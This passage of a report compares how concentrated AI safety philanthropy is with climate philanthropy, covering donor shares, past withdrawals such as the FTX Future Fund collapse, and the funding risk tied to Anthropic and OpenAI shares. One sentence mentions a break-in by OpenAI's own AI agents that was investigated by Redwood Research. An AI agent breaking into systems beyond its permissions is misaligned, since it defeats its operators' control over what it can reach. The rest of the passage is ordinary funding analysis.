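| 2025 | Add Astralis and the Future of Life Institute | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | Add $100 million from small donors | 0.39 | 2.6 |
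| 2026 | None | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2026 | Longview gives $350 million | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and Macroscopic give less | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | Add $200 million from small donors | 0.27 | 3.7 |

### Counting donors instead of advisers

Most of the rows so far are advisers. Counting by donor splits some of those rows into many donors and gives Moskovitz and Tallinn one total each, since their money appears in several rows.

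The recount barely changes the result for 2025. The index would fall only from 0.54 to 0.53 if Good Ventures supplied all of Coefficient Giving's AI money and the donors behind Longview, AISTOF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund were so numerous that each one's squared share was negligible. Longview's $60 million added little to the index even when it was counted as a single donor's money.

The assumption about Good Ventures matters more. Other donors supplied about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025. If they supplied the same share of its AI grants, Moskovitz and Tuna would have given $327 million and the index would be 0.34. Their actual contribution was probably larger, because much of the outside money went to other causes. Forbes India reports that donors including Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, helped start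 funds for reducing lead exposure and promoting economic growth.

For 2026, Manifund's bulletin gives enough detail to split two of the shared rows by donor. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is providing $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. In the first list of funders for Lightcone Commons, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The table below treats Macroscopic as one donor.

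| Donor | Funders used | 2026 expected, $ million | Share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | 1,034 | 55.8 |
| OpenAI Foundation | its own grants | 250 | 13.5 |
| Macroscopic | its own grants | 100 | 5.4 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | 44 | 2.4 |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 1.1 |
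| Jan Beckers | GTR AI Safety Fund | 10 | 0.5 |
| All others | Longview, Astralis, AISTOF and the rest | 394 | 21.3 |

If no one in the last row gives a large amount, the index is:

H = 0.558² + 0.135² + 0.054² + 0.024² + … = 0.33

The index by donor is the same as the index by adviser, to two decimal places. Adding Moskovitz's gifts through other funders to his main total raises the index by 0.02, but dividing Longview and the other shared funds into many small donors lowers it by nearly as much.

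The uncertain parts of the recount can't change the index much. If one person provided all of Longview's $200 million, the index would rise only to 0.35. Lightcone Commons now expects to distribute about $45 million, nearly twice the sum of the first offers, but hasn't said who is providing the rest. If all of that extra money were Moskovitz's, the index would rise by about 0.01.

### The two fields side by side

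The comparison below covers institutional funders in both fields and leaves out most individual giving. The AI safety columns count advisers because Manifund lists most of the money by adviser.

| | US climate grants, 2014–2018 | 23 leading US environmental funders, 2021 | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money a year | $520 million | $3.7 billion | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
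| Largest funder | 7–23% | 16% | 72% | 54% |
| Five largest funders | 35% | 53% | 97% | 89% |
| Concentration index | 0.03–0.08 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Effective number | 13–34 | 13 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

US climate grantmaking in 2014–2018 had between 7 and 18 times as many effective donors as AI safety had in 2025. The difference would look much smaller if every donor were counted equally. Manifund's database Trace has recorded more than 800 AI safety funders since 2007, but most give too little to affect the index.

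Missing grants are unlikely to explain the gap. For AI safety's 2025 index to fall to 0.076, the upper limit for US climate grants, small donors would have had to give about $940 million that Manifund missed, considerably more than all the giving it found.

### Is AI safety just a younger field?

AI safety philanthropy is newer and smaller than climate philanthropy. Climate giving also began with a few foundations, so AI safety giving may be at an earlier stage of the same development.

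US climate grants averaged about $520 million a year from 2014 to 2018, close to the $566 million for AI safety in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The climate field already had at least 13 effective donors at that size, so size doesn't explain the gap.

How much of the difference in concentration is due to age depends on when each field began. Coefficient Giving has made AI grants since 2015, so AI safety philanthropy was about ten years old in 2025. Large-scale climate philanthropy was the same age in 2018, counting from the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations' joint commitment in 2008. Using these start dates, AI safety giving is far more concentrated than climate giving was at the same age.

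AI safety looks less unusual if each field's age is counted from when it became large. In 2008, the three climate foundations promised $200 million a year. AI safety reached a similar level around 2024, when Coefficient Giving committed $168 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $41 million, some of it for other causes. On that basis, AI safety in 2026 would correspond to climate in about 2010.

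Climate giving in 2008 may well have been as concentrated as AI safety giving is expected to be in 2026. If Hewlett, Packard and McKnight had been the only climate donors and had given equal amounts, the concentration index would have been 0.33. A less even split would have raised it, but other foundations also gave, which lowers the estimate. If the three gave two-thirds of the money in equal parts and many small donors gave the rest, the index was about 0.15. If they gave half, it was about 0.08.

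Even with only three donors, a field would need one of them to supply nearly two-thirds of the money to reach AI safety's 2025 concentration index of 0.54. Large-scale climate philanthropy started with several independent foundations, while AI safety has relied mainly on one couple. The field's youth may therefore explain much of the 2026 figure, but it explains the 2025 figure less well.

Further growth could still make AI safety giving less concentrated, as it did for climate. So far, much of the growth has come from the main donor, Coefficient Giving, which accounts for 46 per cent of the expected increase from 2025 to 2026. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another 19 per cent, if its estimate is right.

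Anthropic's stock market listing could produce many more donors. The AI company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, though not only to AI safety. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so their gifts will hardly affect the 2026 figures.

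More money could also bring a different dominant donor. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future funding from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In an optimistic scenario, the foundation supplies about 57 per cent. That share alone would put the index at or above 0.32, which is about the level expected for 2026.

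## What happened when large donors withdrew or slowed down?

Several large climate donors have cut back since 2025, but there is no clear sign yet that total climate philanthropy has fallen. AI safety was hit harder in November 2022, when one of its donors lost its money within days. That donor had awarded $160 million, some of it for AI safety, in little more than half a year.

These cases are natural experiments that allow a comparison of each field before and after large donors pulled back. The comparison is rough because there are only a few cases and other things changed at the same time. The US government turned against climate policy just as climate donors were retreating. In 2022 cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell together, and two of the largest AI safety donors had made their fortunes from one or the other.

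### The Bezos Earth Fund slows down

In 2020 Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030. His Earth Fund gave $519 million in 2021 but $183 million in 2025, and it plans to give at least $400 million in 2026. *Jeff Bezos is giving $25 million to protect the Pacific* (Lake, 2026) puts its grants so far at about $2.4 billion. The Los Angeles Times reports that the fund has allocated 28 per cent of the pledge, or $2.8 billion, which may include money not yet formally granted. By either figure, more than $7 billion of the pledge remains.

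To finish on time, the fund would have to give about $1.8 billion a year for four years, more than four times its plan for 2026. That yearly amount would equal 30 per cent of what all foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024. Fund officials say they still intend to meet the deadline, but they have not announced any new way to spend faster. They say the pace is slow because they choose grants carefully.

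A change of leadership may explain part of the drop in 2025. The fund's chief executive left in February of that year, and Tom Taylor, who had run Amazon's Alexa division, later took over. Politics also disrupted the fund's plan to help electrify every American school bus by 2030. It had committed more than $37 million, counting on federal subsidies that the government then delayed or halted. Its later grants for buses came to only $6 million. Taylor said in March 2026 that "philanthropy's job is not to fill in when the government disappears." Barely 1 per cent of the country's school buses are electric.

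At least one grantee lost its support. Weston's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group* reports that the fund stopped paying for the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses whether companies are cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Grantees working on ocean protection in the Pacific have mainly faced delays. The fund pledged $100 million for that work in 2023, but it made the first round of grants only in 2025 and had awarded $63.3 million by September 2026.

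The fund gave $336 million less in 2025 than in 2021, a drop of nearly two-thirds. That decrease equals only 5.6 per cent of all foundation giving for climate mitigation in 2024. Other foundations increased their giving by many times that amount between 2021 and 2024.

### Gates, Chan and Zuckerberg withdraw

Bill Gates pulled back more quickly. In February 2025 his climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, told many grantees that it would not renew their support. A month later it closed its US policy office and its European unit and laid off most of the staff who worked with partner organisations. Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended* reported more than three dozen layoffs.

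Breakthrough's grants were a small part of the field. *Breakthrough Energy Foundation*, a profile in Impala's grantmaker database, lists about 150 grants in 2024, worth nearly $71.9 million. Even if all of them counted as climate mitigation, they would make up 1.2 per cent of what foundations gave to mitigation that year.

The loss was much more serious for some groups. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank unconnected to Gates's organisation, Breakthrough Energy, lost a grant of about $1.2 million a year. Third Way, a policy group in Washington, had paid for part of its energy team with Breakthrough Energy money. Breakthrough Energy also began looking for another funder for Cipher News, the clean energy news site it had started, as Gelles (2025) reported in the New York Times.

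Many of these groups worked on technologies that older environmental organisations neglect or oppose. Breakthrough was one of the few environmental non-profits to support nuclear power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Its policy staff, who had also helped win the 2022 clean energy tax credits, lost their jobs as Republicans in Congress prepared to repeal those credits. Josh Freed of Third Way expected that the other groups Breakthrough had brought together would carry on the work, though he didn't name a donor who would pay for it.

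Gates's motives are disputed. Ted Nordhaus, who runs the Breakthrough Institute, said he was told that all climate grants had been "zeroed out" so that Gates could concentrate on global health after the government shut down its foreign aid agency. But he had also heard of a reassessment that began months earlier, according to a Heatmap article quoted in Hot Air's *Bill Gates Cuts Staff at His Climate Change Lobbying Group* (2025). People familiar with Gates's thinking told Gelles that he saw little chance of influencing a Republican Congress. If politics was the main reason, it was no coincidence that grantees lost their funder when their work faced the most opposition.

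Breakthrough did not at first cut its investments in clean energy companies, but in February 2026 its Catalyst fund also stopped making new investments, Bloomberg reported in *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026). Catalyst had raised more than $1 billion and backed ten start-ups. The totals for climate philanthropy won't show this loss because the money was investment.

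The third withdrawal involved less money. In October 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, announced $23 million for carbon dioxide removal and $10 million for Breakthrough's fellowship programme. *A New Billionaire Climate Funder* (2021) described these as the couple's first known climate grants. By 2026 the Initiative was winding down its climate work. Its new focus is curing or preventing all disease (Lake, 2026, *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs*).

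Even if the Initiative had kept giving $33 million a year until it left, its exit would have removed less than 1 per cent of foundation giving. But the gift to Breakthrough's fellows shows that donors' decisions can overlap. A programme with two billionaire backers is still at risk if both lose interest in the same few years, although Breakthrough kept this one when it cut its policy work.

### A withdrawal from one country

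In October 2025, the London-based Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) stopped funding American non-profits. CIFF explained in its *Update for our partners* (2025) that it was no longer sure how US policy applied to foreign funders. It called the halt a precaution until the authorities clarified the rules.

According to *The Foreigner Radicalizing U.S. Policy* (2025), CIFF gave American organisations more than $553 million from 2014 to 2023. The source is an attack on the foundation's billionaire founder, Christopher Hohn, published a month before the halt. By its figures, the amount at stake averaged about $55 million a year, equal to just under 1 per cent of worldwide foundation giving for climate mitigation in 2024. Some of the money probably went to CIFF's other causes, such as child health.

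CIFF planned to move the money to partners outside the United States, according to Devex's *Major foundation pauses grants to US, citing unclear policy changes*. Total climate philanthropy might therefore not fall, even though American groups would have lost a large funder.

### What happened to climate giving as a whole

Other donors, including Steve Ballmer and Sergey Brin, gave more during the same period, and MacKenzie Scott's environmental giving rose sharply in 2025. Michael Bloomberg announced his latest $590 million in June 2026. Many prominent philanthropists were backing away from climate at the time, according to SEJ's summary of a New York Times report.

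These increases could easily exceed the losses. Declines of $336 million at the Earth Fund since 2021, $72 million at Breakthrough and $33 million at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative total $441 million, or about 7 per cent of foundation giving in 2024. Foundation giving grew by nearly three times that amount in 2024 alone. The total is a high estimate, because part of the Earth Fund's decline may have come before 2024.

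Scott's climate gifts could match the total that Breakthrough's grantees lost without reaching those grantees. Her largest known climate gifts in 2025 went to protecting forests and reducing methane, while many of Breakthrough's grantees were trying to influence American energy policy.

Experts disagree about whether total climate giving is still growing. Menon and Dooley report early signs from ClimateWorks' surveys and interviews that giving held steady or rose in 2025. Randall Kempner, who directs the Climate Philanthropy Catalyst Coalition, told Bloomberg that it may be falling. He said that since Donald Trump's election, some donors have avoided funding environmental justice or campaigns to phase out fossil fuels so as not to provoke the government. Trump has threatened to revoke the tax exemption of non-profits he dislikes. Kempner said the government's actions had so far fallen short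 of its threats, but that people were still afraid.

For 2025, the ClimateWorks evidence is stronger because it comes from the funders themselves, though the final figures may differ. Kempner may still be right about 2026. He may also be right about the most controversial work even if total giving doesn't fall, because frightened donors can move their money to safer projects without giving less.

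### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was once worth more than $22 billion. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donated money and time. His fund paid for work on AI risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future.

Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that when the FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's leaders resigned together, saying they expected many of its promised grants to go unpaid.

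Only part of the $160 million was for AI safety. One award of $10 million was for a universal Covid vaccine, and $13.9 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement. Longview Philanthropy, the adviser that is now a leading AI safety funder, was to receive $15 million. Grantees also received less than the announced sums. Our World in Data, a research site, turned down an offer of $7.5 million after examining the fund and took none of its money.

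Grants paid in yearly instalments were the most at risk. Bankman-Fried's separate family foundation had promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics. ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022, but the foundation put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica could continue the project with other income, but a small research group with one main funder might have had to stop.

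The Future Fund's grantees could not be sure of keeping money they had already received. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company to demand the return of payments made in the 90 days before it filed, which for FTX meant from mid-August 2022. The company had two years to bring such claims. In February 2023 it asked those who had received FTX money to return it by the end of the month, without naming the Future Fund's grantees. According to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, none of these grantees had yet received a formal demand. They still had to choose between spending the money and keeping it in case they had to repay it.

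### Who replaced the Future Fund's money?

Other funders added money, but much less than the Future Fund had awarded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, gave about $18 million in 2022 and expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023. Four new grantmaking groups together committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, some of it from Tallinn and other existing donors. Coefficient Giving planned to raise its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million.

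These increases total at most about $84 million, roughly half of the $160 million. This is an optimistic estimate of how much was replaced, because most of Coefficient Giving's extra $50 million could have gone to global health or farm animals. But the estimate also leaves out smaller donors, who may have helped some grantees privately.

The shortage was clear by the summer of 2023. Lightspeed Grants, one of the new groups, received about 600 applications for its $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that it would fall $450,000 short each month for the next six months, or $2.7 million in total. Stephen McAleese, who compiled estimates of AI safety funding, projected that the main funders would spend about 30 per cent less on it in 2023 than in 2022. Other observers thought his projection was too pessimistic because it probably underestimated Coefficient Giving's grants, but they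 agreed that spending was likely to fall.

The loss also made the remaining money more concentrated. When a donor with share x leaves and the others give the same amounts as before, each remaining donor's share is divided by 1 − x. Suppose, for illustration, that Coefficient Giving had supplied 60 per cent of AI safety funding, the Future Fund 30 per cent and many small donors the rest. Without the Future Fund, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or 86 per cent, and the effective number of donors would fall from 2.2 to 1.4.

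Grantees also lost funding they had hoped for but had not yet been promised. If the Future Fund had reached its upper target of $1 billion a year, it would have given more than Coefficient Giving did to all its causes combined. Some people had started projects or changed careers in the hope of this funding, and their losses would not appear as cancelled grants.

### Coefficient Giving raises its bar

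Coefficient Giving was already becoming more selective when the Future Fund collapsed. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz's Meta shares, which lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Kahn puts Moskovitz's wealth that November at $6.8 billion. Coefficient Giving raised its bar, the minimum good it expects from each dollar it grants.

The resulting cuts seem to have fallen mainly on causes other than AI safety. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expected its funding from Coefficient Giving to fall from $251 million in 2023 to $71 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's staff believed that groups working on global catastrophic risks, including AI, could make good use of more money than before, so AI safety gained a larger place in its plans even though the donor had less money.

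AI safety groups still found money harder to get, but the share price was only one reason. In September 2023 Coefficient Giving had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and its AI teams lacked the staff to assess every plausible application. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money partly because Coefficient Giving had replaced its direct funding with an offer to match up to $3.5 million in gifts from others. The two organisations had chosen this change to depend less on each other. Nobody can tell from the shortage alone how much falling wealth, too few staff and the Future Fund's failure each contributed.

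Demand for grants was also rising. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and interest in AI safety grew quickly. With more applicants, funders would have turned away more people in 2023 even if their budgets had stayed the same.

### Good Ventures drops some kinds of work

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas through Coefficient Giving, for reasons that had little to do with a loss of wealth. These areas included Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the rationality community, a movement centred on the online forum LessWrong.

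Groups in these areas lost access to most of the field's money at once. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund guessed that only about a quarter of AI safety funding from philanthropy was still available to them. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, faced a serious shortfall. Non-trivial, a programme for high-school students, needed another $1 million.

Tallinn's fund again covered part of the shortfall. It had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in its main 2024 round but gave more than $19 million, although not all of this went to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. The fund then published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, a newer donor, was also beginning to make larger grants.

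The field's total funding doesn't show these losses. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, while some AI safety groups were urgently searching for a new main donor.

### Comparing the size of the losses

The table compares each loss with other giving at about the same time. It leaves out the Good Ventures withdrawals because the foundation didn't publish the amounts.

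| Donor | Money lost | Compared with | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos Earth Fund | $336 million less in 2025 than in 2021 | all foundation climate giving, 2024 | 5.6% |
| Breakthrough Energy | $72 million in grants a year | all foundation climate giving, 2024 | 1.2% |
| CIFF | $55 million a year for US groups | all foundation climate giving, 2024 | 0.9% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | $33 million in grants | all foundation climate giving, 2024 | 0.6% |
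| FTX Future Fund | $160 million in awards | Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes, 2022 | 25% |

The last row uses a different comparison because both funders supported many causes besides AI safety. If McAleese's projection is roughly right, AI safety funding fell by about 30 per cent. If climate foundations' giving fell by the same share from its 2024 level, they would give $1.8 billion less in a year, a drop more than three times what the Earth Fund gave in 2021.

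The 2022 downturn allows a more direct comparison because it affected both fields at once. Climate donations from individuals fell that year, and some foundations paused their grants to rethink their strategies. But other foundations gave more, as Helene Desanlis of ClimateWorks told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and total climate giving stayed roughly level. It then grew by about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Esmaeili and colleagues, when AI safety groups were short of money.

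The larger number of climate donors probably helped the field cope when some cut back, but climate philanthropy was also older and many times bigger. It did not have to deal with anything like the FTX bankruptcy. Bezos, Gates and Zuckerberg were still extremely rich when they cut back, and most of their grantees had some warning.

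## How exposed is each field to the next loss of funding?

A field can lose income because one large donor leaves or because many donors cut back in the same year. The concentration index measures only the first risk. A field with twenty equal donors has a low index, but if all twenty hold shares in the same company, a fall in its share price can reduce every gift at once.

### How donors' risks add up

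Suppose every donor's annual giving has the same standard deviation, v, measured as a percentage of that donor's annual average, and any two donors' giving has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means changes in the two donors' giving are unrelated, and 1 means their giving rises and falls together.

If donor i supplies a share sᵢ of the money, the variance of the field's total is the sum of each donor's own variance and a term for every pair of donors:

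variance = v² × (sum of all sᵢ²) + r × v² × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs)

The first sum is the concentration index, H. The shares add up to 1, so the square of their sum is also 1. That square consists of H plus the products for all the pairs (counting each pair in both orders), which means that the second sum must be 1 − H. Taking the square root gives:

variation of the total = v × √(r + (1 − r)H)

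The table uses v = 40 per cent for illustration. For AI safety, the index is 0.54 in 2025 and will be 0.33 in 2026 if the main funders carry out their plans. For climate, the table uses an index of 0.05, near the middle of the range for US climate grants.

| Concentration index | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| 0.33 | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 23% | 31% |
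| Close to 0 (countless small donors) | 0% | 22% | 31% |

If donors act independently, lowering the concentration index from 0.54 to 0.05 cuts the variation in funding from 29 to 9 per cent. If their giving has a correlation of 0.6, the same change cuts it only from 36 to 31 per cent, and adding any number of donors would barely reduce it further.

Having more donors makes funding steadier because their individual reasons for giving more or less tend to cancel out. For example, one donor may lose interest in the same year that another sells a company. But a stock market crash or a hostile government affects many donors in the same direction, so adding more donors of the same kind can't reduce the variation below v × √r.

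A field's funding can therefore become less concentrated without becoming more secure. AI safety's concentration index is set to fall from 0.54 to 0.33, but if its donors had been independent in 2025, a rise in their correlation from 0 to 0.31 would cancel the benefit.

### Which AI safety donors depend on AI companies?

In a real field, each pair of donors has its own correlation, and r is an average weighted toward pairs with large shares. Pairs that match Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna with another donor carry about three-quarters of the weight in the 2026 figures, so r for AI safety depends mostly on how closely other donors' wealth moves with theirs.

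Several AI safety donors were early investors in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) took part. These investors and the OpenAI Foundation account for 78 per cent of the AI safety giving expected in 2026.

That percentage overstates the dependence, because an early investor may have sold shares or may have many other assets. Forbes India put Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025, about 2 per cent of their combined personal and foundation wealth. They own no stake in OpenAI.

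Their Anthropic stake must have risen a lot in value since then. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* puts the share price in the September 2025 funding round at $14.10, adjusted for a later split. If the $500 million estimate used that price, the couple held about 35 million shares. At the listing price of $83, those would be worth about $3 billion, or roughly an eighth of their fortune if the rest hadn't changed. The couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, so any gains should go to philanthropy.

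Tallinn's dependence is harder to estimate. He led the 2021 round, but there is no reliable figure for what his holding is worth now. This uncertainty hardly matters for the correlation of the field as a whole, because he is expected to supply only 2.4 per cent of the money in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation depends almost entirely on one company, OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still uses the 2025 value of $130 billion for its stake, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $222 billion if newer investors haven't diluted it.

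### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, so shareholders will soon be able to give away what had been paper wealth. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels for this giving, all of which pay in Anthropic shares.

The first is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of its stock. The second is gifts from employees, about half of whom take part in a programme in which the company adds one or three shares for every share they donate. The third is the co-founders' pledges. Anthropic's prospectus calls these "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders have no legal duty to keep them.

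Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's shares, which add up to about 1.7 billion. The 80 per cent they pledged would be worth $113 billion at $83 a share, close to the Associated Press's $112 billion. The next table values all the holdings on the same basis. The employees' row scales down a TechCrunch estimate, cited by Canelakes, that assumed $95 a share.

| Holder | Holding | Value at $83 a share, or OpenAI's June valuation |
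|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | perhaps 35 million Anthropic shares | $3 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of 1.7 billion shares | $113 billion |
| Anthropic staff, with company match | pledged and matching shares | $66 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | $70 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $222 billion |

Most of this money isn't designated for AI safety and may never be. The founders haven't chosen recipients. According to Olson, Anthropic intends to continue its safety research in-house and use the fund for other giving, perhaps to help workers displaced by AI. The holdings affect the risk to AI safety philanthropy only to the extent that their owners fund it.

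The values are also unstable. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December. Over those eight days, the founders' pledges would have risen from about $100 billion to $165 billion.

The value of the Public Benefit Fund could change by a larger percentage than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the listing price. If the share price rose 50 per cent to $124.50 and the board added the shares, the fund would more than double, from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

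### Why the lock-ups matter

After a listing, insiders usually have to hold their shares for a set period called a lock-up. During that time, donors with most of their wealth in one company can't easily diversify. Most holders of Anthropic shares face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end on 17 May 2027. The founders must wait up to 365 days, though Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings around the 180-day mark. Both lock-ups can end early depending on the company's quarterly results.

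Employees have a slightly different schedule. They could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before a planned sale. They therefore can't sell quickly to protect a planned donation from a falling share price.

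Lock-ups can also lead donors to sell at the same time. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts about 1.3 billion shares that come out of lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, more than Anthropic sold in the listing. Its author, the fund manager Michael Kramer, expects the extra supply to put downward pressure on the share price. Holders don't have to sell on those dates, but if many do, gifts from employees who waited to donate will be worth less.

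The risk should ease once holders are free to sell their shares and move the money into government bonds or a broad index fund, though donors who keep their shares in the hope of further gains will still depend on Anthropic's share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers were struggling in March 2026 to find employees willing to sell.

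### How closely would these donors move together?

The seven founders will make their own decisions about giving, but until they can sell their shares, their wealth depends on the same share price. If each founder's giving varied by 40 per cent and the correlation between any two founders' giving were 0.9, their combined giving would vary by 38 per cent, almost as much as one founder's.

The wealth of donors who hold shares in different AI companies would rise and fall together less closely. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and investors, so one may gain when the other loses. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic seemed to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue and that private buyers were less keen on OpenAI's shares. But both companies depend on investors' confidence in AI. When Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest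 IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* called this unwelcome news for OpenAI, which hopes to list its shares in 2027.

Anthropic's shares have not always moved with other technology shares. On 23 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by about 6 per cent while Anthropic fell by 1.4 per cent. The next day the Nasdaq fell by 1.5 per cent and Anthropic by 6.5 per cent. A few days of trading in a new share can't establish a correlation, but they give little reason to assume that all technology fortunes rise and fall together.

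If AI company shares lost half their value and donors cut their gifts in proportion, AI safety would lose roughly 10 to 26 per cent of the funding expected in 2026. The low figure is for a case where an eighth of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving and all of the OpenAI Foundation's depends on those shares, together about a fifth of the field's money. The high figure is for a case where every other donor's money depends on them too, which brings the total to about half.

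A crash might also pull down Meta's shares, the original source of Moskovitz's fortune. If the rest of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth fell by 30 per cent, the field's total loss would be 25 to 40 per cent. For now, the field would lose more, 56 per cent, if the couple stopped giving altogether, though that is perhaps less likely than a fall in AI shares.

New gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff would make AI safety funding depend less on Moskovitz and more on Anthropic's share price. That would reduce the risk much more if the new donors diversified soon after the lock-ups end than if they kept their shares.

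### Is it bad for safety money to follow AI shares?

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. On this view, funding for such work could run out when AI shares fall. The argument applies more to future funding than to current funding, since Good Ventures has so far funded the field mainly from a Facebook fortune.

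An opposing argument is known as mission hedging. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Brigitte Roth Tran, 2019) showed that a foundation can sometimes do more good by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because when those companies prosper, the problem gets worse and the foundation has more money to fight it. AI shares might likewise pay out most when AI is advancing fastest and safety research is most urgent.

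Mission hedging works only if AI share prices rise and fall with the danger from AI. Anthropic's price could fall because a rival built a more powerful model or because employees were selling, and neither would make AI safer. The hedge also does little for a research group that has to pay salaries through a downturn. It is a better reason for a large foundation with years of reserves to hold AI shares than for the field to rely on donors whose giving each year depends on the value of their shares.

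### What could make climate donors cut back together?

Climate donors' fortunes come from more varied sources than those of AI safety donors. Michael Bloomberg made his money selling financial data, Christopher Hohn and C. Frederick Taylor made theirs in hedge funds, and the IKEA Foundation gets its money from a furniture company. The Hewlett and Packard foundations both began with shares in the same computer company, but they have had decades to diversify.

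Technology shares are still an important common factor, since they fund the giving of Jeff Bezos, MacKenzie Scott, Steve Ballmer and Sergey Brin. If Amazon's shares had halved in 2021 and Bezos and Scott had cut their gifts in proportion, the combined giving of the 23 leading US environmental funders would have dropped by about 13 per cent.

The two fields share some risk. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, which Protos has put at $190 billion, so a collapse in AI valuations would also affect some climate donors, though less strongly because Amazon has many other businesses.

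US politics can also affect many donors' giving at once, even if their wealth doesn't change. But after 2024, some climate donors gave more while others pulled back, and mixed responses like these make donors' giving less correlated across the field as a whole. Giving may still be highly correlated for the most controversial work, such as campaigns against fossil fuels.

The totals suggest that climate foundations have been fairly independent of one another. Their combined giving rose by roughly 12 per cent in 2022, 26 per cent in 2023 and 25 per cent in 2024, and these growth rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With v = 40 per cent and an index of 0.05, the formula gives a standard deviation of 9 per cent if donors are independent and 23 per cent if their correlation is 0.3. But three years of growth are weak evidence, and neither v nor the index comes from the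 same data.

Climate's low concentration gives it little protection if its donors are much more correlated than those in AI safety. With an index of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.3, climate's variation is 23 per cent, the same as for AI safety in 2026 with independent donors. Nothing in the record suggests that climate donors are more correlated. AI safety donors have more in common, and the new ones will probably increase that similarity.

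### What softens a shock

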